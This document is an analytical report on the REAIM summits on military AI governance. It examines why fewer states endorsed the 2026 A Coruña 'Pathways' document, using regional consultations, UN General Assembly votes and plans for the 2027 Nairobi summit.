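RSIS reports that the summit was originally due in the second half of 2025, and argues that states appear to have lost momentum in the meantime. This is an inference, and the timing of the summits doesn't support it. Almost 17 months passed between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, but almost 19 had passed between The Hague and Seoul, and endorsements rose after that longer gap. Work on military AI also continued between Seoul and A Coruña. UNIDIR held the regional consultations, the Global Commission published its report in September 2025, and the UN General Assembly adopted its second resolution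 on military AI.

The delay may also have mattered because it moved the summit to a bad time. By February 2026, European governments had spent several weeks worrying that the United States might annex Greenland, a Danish territory. A summit in autumn 2025 would have avoided that quarrel, but not the longer-running ones over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies, which RSIS also mentions.

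Lower attendance explains some of the fall in endorsements since Seoul, as eleven fewer countries came to A Coruña. If the 85 that did come had endorsed at Seoul's rate of 64 percent, the Pathways would have had about 54 endorsers, seven fewer than the Blueprint. The actual shortfall was 26 on the closing day and 16 by July, so by this estimate attendance accounts for between a quarter and just under half of it. The effect of attendance may be smaller than seven endorsements, because the countries that stay away may be the ones least likely to endorse.

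Five more countries attended the A Coruña summit than the first summit in The Hague, but 12 fewer had endorsed its document by July, so lower attendance does not explain the fall in endorsements.

### Whether American allies followed Washington

Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, as Dawn reported. They were also unsure how transatlantic relations would develop in the coming months and years. This is the closest thing to an explanation from governments, though Dawn did not name the delegates or their countries.

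Just Security reported in the week of the summit, before it opened, that the United States would not actively drive the discussions as it had at the earlier summits. Its absence as an organiser may have reduced the number of endorsements, even among governments that weren't influenced by its opinion. Governments often join non-binding texts because a larger partner asks them to, and presumably fewer American diplomats were asking in 2026. No delegate has given this explanation on the record.

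Most American allies endorsed the Pathways although the United States did not. They include 24 of the other 31 NATO members, among them Canada and Denmark, the ally with the most direct grievance against Washington. Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which have defence treaties with the United States, also endorsed. These 28 allies are more than 60 percent of the endorsing states. In 2023, 31 allies endorsed the Call to Action, counting all of today's NATO members as allies, so allies account for only three of the net loss of 12 states since then. The United States accounts for one, and countries outside these alliances for the other eight.

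The net figure is small because new endorsements partly offset the losses. Seven NATO members that endorsed in 2023 did not do so in 2026: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. Albania, Hungary and Iceland endorsed in 2026 but not in 2023. All seven that dropped out are in central or eastern Europe, and the Baltic states and Poland depend more than most on American protection against Russia. A government in that position might well have avoided a joint text that Washington had refused.

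But the same four countries would also have had a purely military reason to hesitate. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side has a reason not to restrain itself even though all would be better off if everyone did. He said they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves against adversaries, and that Russia and China were moving very fast. Brekelmans is the only serving minister whose remarks directly address why states might not endorse. He was speaking about governments in general, though, and his own endorsed, so his remarks do not show why any particular country declined.

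The lists aren't enough to tell these two motives apart, because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland border Russia and also depend heavily on the United States. Neither motive was decisive everywhere. Slovakia does not border Russia, while Finland and Norway border it, belong to NATO, and still endorsed. Ukraine also endorsed, although it needs American support and has more reason than any other country to fear a military disadvantage.

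Transatlantic tension is an even less plausible explanation for the six missing Middle Eastern states. The American refusal might have influenced Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar, which host American forces, but it is hard to see why it would have mattered to Yemen or Palestine. The delegates may well be right about the governments they had in mind, but their account would still leave most of the missing states unexplained.

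The quarrel with Washington may explain late endorsements better than refusals. A government that hesitates because of a diplomatic crisis can wait a few weeks and then join, and ten governments did join after the summit. If some of them were European allies waiting to see how the quarrel developed, the closing-day count of 35 made the lasting damage look worse than it was.

### The parallel process at the UN

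Some observers have attributed the weak support to the General Assembly's work on military AI, which began after the Seoul summit, arguing that governments with a UN forum no longer needed separate summits. RSIS calls this explanation misleading, because REAIM's two founders sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to bring the summits' ideas to more countries.

That reply shows what the founders wanted but not how other governments responded. A foreign ministry with two or three arms-control specialists has to choose which meetings to prepare for, whoever sponsors them, and might reasonably prefer the forum where every state has a seat. The Pathways may encourage this choice, since paragraph 2 describes REAIM as a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas" that reinforce parallel initiatives. If the summits exist to supply ideas to other forums, a government loses little by not endorsing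 the document and considering the ideas later at the UN.

The timing fits this explanation reasonably well. The General Assembly had adopted no resolution on military AI when governments endorsed the Blueprint, and it had adopted two by the time they met in A Coruña. But the first UN meeting under those resolutions was still four months away, so governments were comparing an existing summit with a process that had barely started. They could also support both, as the founders did.

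No government that dropped out seems to have cited the UN as its reason. India and Russia have said they prefer UN forums, but neither had endorsed a REAIM document before, so this can't explain the fall in endorsements. The explanation is therefore an inference, though RSIS was too quick to dismiss it. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, told the summit that REAIM was at an "inflection point", and UNIDIR added that governments would need to keep the growing UN processes and other efforts coherent to make the best use of limited resources. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported in October that the UN was launching another initiative on the subject, so governments with few diplomats will probably feel this competition more strongly by the time of the Nairobi summit.

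## Africa, Latin America and Asia: consultations, UN votes and the Nairobi summit

Between summits, the organisers tried to bring in more governments from Africa, Latin America and Asia, mainly through regional consultations. South Korea and the Netherlands convened five in 2024, before the Seoul summit, and five more with Spain in 2025, before A Coruña. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher, attended all ten. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) covers the first round, and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) covers the second.

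| Region | 2024 (local co-host) | 2025 (local co-host) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Singapore, 27 February (Singapore) | Seoul, 20–21 May (South Korea) |
| Middle East and neighbouring regions | Istanbul, 23 May (Turkey) | Islamabad, 17–18 June (Pakistan) |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Geneva and online, 5 June (France) |
| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June (Kenya) | Nairobi, 27–28 August (Kenya) |
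| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June (Chile and Costa Rica) | New York and online, 8–9 December (none) |

Latin America had the weakest second round of consultations, because the meeting took place outside the region and only eight weeks before the summit. The organisers had first scheduled the summit for 11 and 12 September 2025, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Without the postponement, Latin American governments might have had no second consultation before the summit.

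The Singapore meeting is the only one with a published list of participants. Besides the three co-hosts, 12 countries sent foreign and defence officials, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Five of the 12 had endorsed the Call to Action (Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia and Mongolia), and four later endorsed the Pathways (Australia, Japan, Pakistan and the Philippines). The other five (India, Indonesia, New Zealand, Thailand and Vietnam) are on neither the 2023 nor the 2026 list. The best evidence that the consultations worked is that Pakistan and the Philippines, which had not endorsed the Call to Action, endorsed the Blueprint seven months after the meeting. But they are only two of the 12 governments, and they may have had other reasons.

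### What governments asked for

In 2024, governments wanted regular, formal channels for sharing knowledge, including technical knowledge about computing power, data and systems whose reasoning is hard to inspect. Afina reported that they also wanted to move beyond principles and political commitments, and to know what each of the many parallel forums was for. They disagreed about regulation, which risks mattered most and what the talks should eventually produce.

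The Latin American meetings covered policing, border security and organised crime as well as military uses of AI. The first three are the more pressing security concerns in much of the region, so a document limited to the "military domain" may seem less urgent there than in Europe or East Asia.

By 2025, governments were more concerned with putting principles into practice. They described unequal access to expertise, data and infrastructure as a lasting feature of the field, and wanted to work more closely with the companies that build the systems. They also asked for a clear strategy for REAIM that would not duplicate or compete with the UN. Afina wrote that many governments preferred the UN for talks between governments, but did not say which ones.

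The wish to move beyond principles seems at odds with the outcome in A Coruña, where the most practical of the three texts received the fewest endorsements. One likely reason is that governments were asking for help, such as tools, training and access to engineers, while the Pathways mostly added to their tasks. A defence ministry without AI specialists gains little from a recommendation to keep audit trails unless someone shows it how.

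All three documents acknowledge the problem. Paragraph 15 of the Call to Action says that "all states, especially developing countries" need international exchange to benefit from military AI and deal with its risks, and paragraph 18 invites states to organise research, training courses and capacity-building. The Blueprint goes a little further, linking capacity-building to developing countries' full participation in talks on governance (paragraph 15) and committing endorsers to more cooperation on it (paragraph 16). Neither text includes a budget, a timetable or a responsible body. The Pathways mention regional centres of excellence, which could train people, and REAIM (2026) lists regional expertise among the summits' particular strengths.

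Rachel Adams, who heads a research organisation on AI governance, told a plenary session in Seoul how large the gap in AI between countries is. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Bridging the AI Divide*, Adams doubted that donated computing power would do much to close it, because the leading countries are so far ahead. Countries that don't build their own models can adapt foreign ones, but the skills needed are also scarce. Adams proposed an African research centre on AI and peace, and suggested that the African Union develop its own policies on military AI.

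### Endorsers by region

The consultations did not increase the number of endorsers from these regions. The counts below exclude China and, for the Blueprint, include only countries named in press reports and commentaries.

| Region | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 (named endorsers only) | Pathways, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4: Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia, Zimbabwe | None named | 4: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal |
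| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3: Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador | None named | 3: Chile, Ecuador, Panama |
| Asia, except Japan, Singapore and South Korea | 2: Malaysia, Mongolia | Brunei, Pakistan, Philippines | 2: Pakistan, Philippines |
| Middle East | 6: Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Yemen | None named | 0 |
| Total | 15 | Unknown | 9 |

The number of governments fell from 15 to nine because the Middle East went from six to none, even though its governments had consultations in Istanbul and Islamabad. The total for the other regions stayed at nine, with six governments joining and six dropping out.

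The nine held steady while the total number of endorsers fell, so their share rose from 16 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2026. But only four of Africa's 54 UN members and three of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the Pathways.

Governments that helped to organise the process were much more likely to endorse. Singapore, Turkey, Kenya, Chile and Pakistan each co-hosted a consultation and endorsed the Pathways. Costa Rica also helped to organise the process but did not endorse them. Singapore and Kenya also co-hosted the Seoul summit. Singapore had already endorsed the Call to Action, so co-hosting didn't change its position. Kenya was not on the 2023 list of endorsers, but it later co-hosted two consultations, endorsed the Pathways and agreed to host the next summit. It presumably endorsed the Blueprint too, though the published reports do not name it. Co-hosting may have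 built support within the Kenyan government, or Kenya may have volunteered because it was already interested.

### Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Nigeria and Indonesia

None of these five large countries endorsed the Call to Action or the Pathways. Indonesia did not endorse the Blueprint either, according to RSIS's count of Southeast Asian endorsers. Whether the other four endorsed it in 2024 is unconfirmed, though reporters would probably have mentioned it if Brazil or South Africa had done so after not endorsing the Call to Action in The Hague.

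None of the five seems to have published its reasons for not endorsing. Governments were asked at the consultations about obstacles to endorsing, but their answers are public only in summary. A preference for the UN is the best-supported explanation, because Afina heard it from many states. It also fits countries like Brazil and Indonesia, which have long worked through UN bodies where they have the same vote as a great power.

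Some Latin American governments probably did not endorse the REAIM documents partly because they want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, a week after the summit in The Hague, governments from the region met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Governments that want binding rules may fear that voluntary ones will replace them. This could explain why Costa Rica co-hosted a REAIM consultation but is on neither the Dutch nor the Spanish list of endorsers. Wanting a treaty does not always prevent endorsement, however, since Austria also wants binding rules and endorsed the Pathways.

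Limited staff is a better explanation for small countries than for these five. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* argued that many states lack the money or technical knowledge to participate meaningfully in the talks. The Canadian peace research group recommended that the summit in Spain hold special sessions for these states. But Mexico had enough diplomats to explain its votes on military AI at the UN in both 2024 and 2025, and to speak on a separate resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

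### The votes in New York

The Netherlands and South Korea also led two General Assembly resolutions on military AI. Resolution 79/239, from 2024, led to a report by the UN Secretary-General that collected governments' views. Resolution 80/58, from 2025, set up a three-day meeting to discuss it. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on each draft before the full Assembly did. The vote totals for each year come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) and *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

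| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| 79/239, General Assembly, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| 80/58, First Committee, 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| 80/58, General Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports 166 votes in favour in the 2025 committee vote, rather than 163. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but said the new one risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

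Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Nigeria, Indonesia, India and China did not oppose the 2025 draft in committee. In the full Assembly, 167 of the 193 members voted yes and 16 cast no recorded vote, so most of these seven very probably voted in favour.

At least 122 states voted for resolution 80/58 but have not endorsed the Pathways. This minimum is the 167 votes in favour minus the 45 endorsers, and the actual number is higher if any endorser missed the vote. The equivalent minimum for resolution 79/239 and the Blueprint is 98.

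Voting yes on a UN resolution is much easier than endorsing a REAIM document. Diplomats in New York deal with dozens of disarmament drafts each autumn, so one more yes vote takes little extra work. A government has to decide to endorse a REAIM document, usually after its foreign and defence ministries have agreed. The resolutions also call for less, mainly a report and a meeting, while the Pathways recommend changes in how armed forces test, review and record their systems.

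The votes therefore show that most of the missing governments want to discuss military AI, but not that they agree with REAIM's principles. Israel, however, has endorsed no REAIM document and also voted against the 2025 resolution, so it seems cautious about addressing military AI in any forum.

Support at the UN also falls when resolutions are more demanding. In 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. According to Klare, it called on nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of these weapons. It received 49 fewer votes in favour than resolution 80/58. Nuclear alliances make the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that the gap in support between the UN and the A Coruña summit comes partly from the content of the texts, not just the choice of forum.

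### The UN talks in 2026

The meeting under resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) reports that governments discussed topics from basic terms to next steps but produced no specific points of agreement. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions as adding a new forum to those already dealing with the subject. The UN's disarmament office was due to summarise the exchanges for the General Assembly's autumn session.

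The First Committee took up disarmament again in October and November. Public reports do not yet make clear what it decided about military AI or whether the Geneva exchanges will continue.

The separate talks on autonomous weapons also ended without a clear result. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a final declaration in Geneva in November and approved estimated costs for 2027. The conference's public report does not show whether negotiations will begin on the binding rules that some governments were holding out for, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

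UNIDIR's new initiative may compete with REAIM more directly. The institute set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October it announced a forum within the centre where people from "every relevant sector" would work together on military AI, ABC News reported. It is also developing voluntary guidelines for companies and studying how armed groups might misuse AI.

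Paragraph 5 of the Pathways says that the REAIM summits' "distinct added value" lies in bringing governments together with industry, academics and others. UNIDIR can now offer something similar under the UN's name, with financial support from Russia, which has objected to REAIM partly because it was left out. But UNIDIR is a research institute, and governments do not negotiate or adopt texts there. It has also worked closely with REAIM's hosts, so UNIDIR and REAIM could share the work.

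### Nairobi, April 2027

Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, announced in Geneva on 19 June 2026 that Nairobi would host the fourth summit on 7 and 8 April 2027. The UN exchanges there had ended two days earlier. Kenya will be the first host in Africa and the first from the Global South, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026).

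Thigo said the summit would turn commitments into practical action by strengthening institutions, training people and getting governments, armed forces, companies and researchers to work together. Kenya's Ministry of Defence also expects discussion of regional capacity and of rules for partnerships between defence ministries and private firms. These aims are close to what governments asked for in the consultations. Kenya is in the core group of states behind the UN resolutions, so it has little reason to treat the summit as a rival to the UN. The ministry did not mention a new document for governments to endorse.

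Harjani argues that a new document should not be the summit's main aim, and proposes three other uses for it:

- Working groups could write guidelines on particular problems. The idea comes from a separate American declaration on military AI, whose endorsers formed groups on assurance, accountability and oversight in November 2024. The work stopped a few months later, when the US administration changed.
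- A permanent platform could involve private companies, which are often missing from talks between governments.
- Larger regional consultations could train officials from more countries, with a bigger role for regional organisations.

The case for a company platform has weakened since Harjani proposed it in July, because UNIDIR has started similar work. The American example shows that the working groups would need a government willing to keep them going for years. Larger consultations fit Kenya's stated aims best and would reach governments that have never endorsed anything, but no host has publicly promised the money for them.

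The case for another document is reasonable, and some of it comes from Harjani's own comparison with the UN. Dozens of governments accept REAIM's texts, while the Geneva exchanges had not yet identified specific areas of consensus, and a summit without a text would give up that advantage. A deadline also forces ministries to settle their positions, and African governments would have more influence over a document negotiated in Nairobi than they had over the earlier ones.

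The main risk is another fall in the number of endorsements. News reports would compare the new total with earlier ones, and a lower total would make the summit series look weaker whatever the text contained. A fourth set of recommendations could also distract from the third, which many endorsers have probably barely begun to carry out.

Kenya could instead ask more governments to join the Pathways, as ten did after the summit in A Coruña. Its ministry says the Nairobi consultations involved 17 African countries, and at least 13 of those have not endorsed the document. If those 13 joined, the total would rise from 45 to 58.
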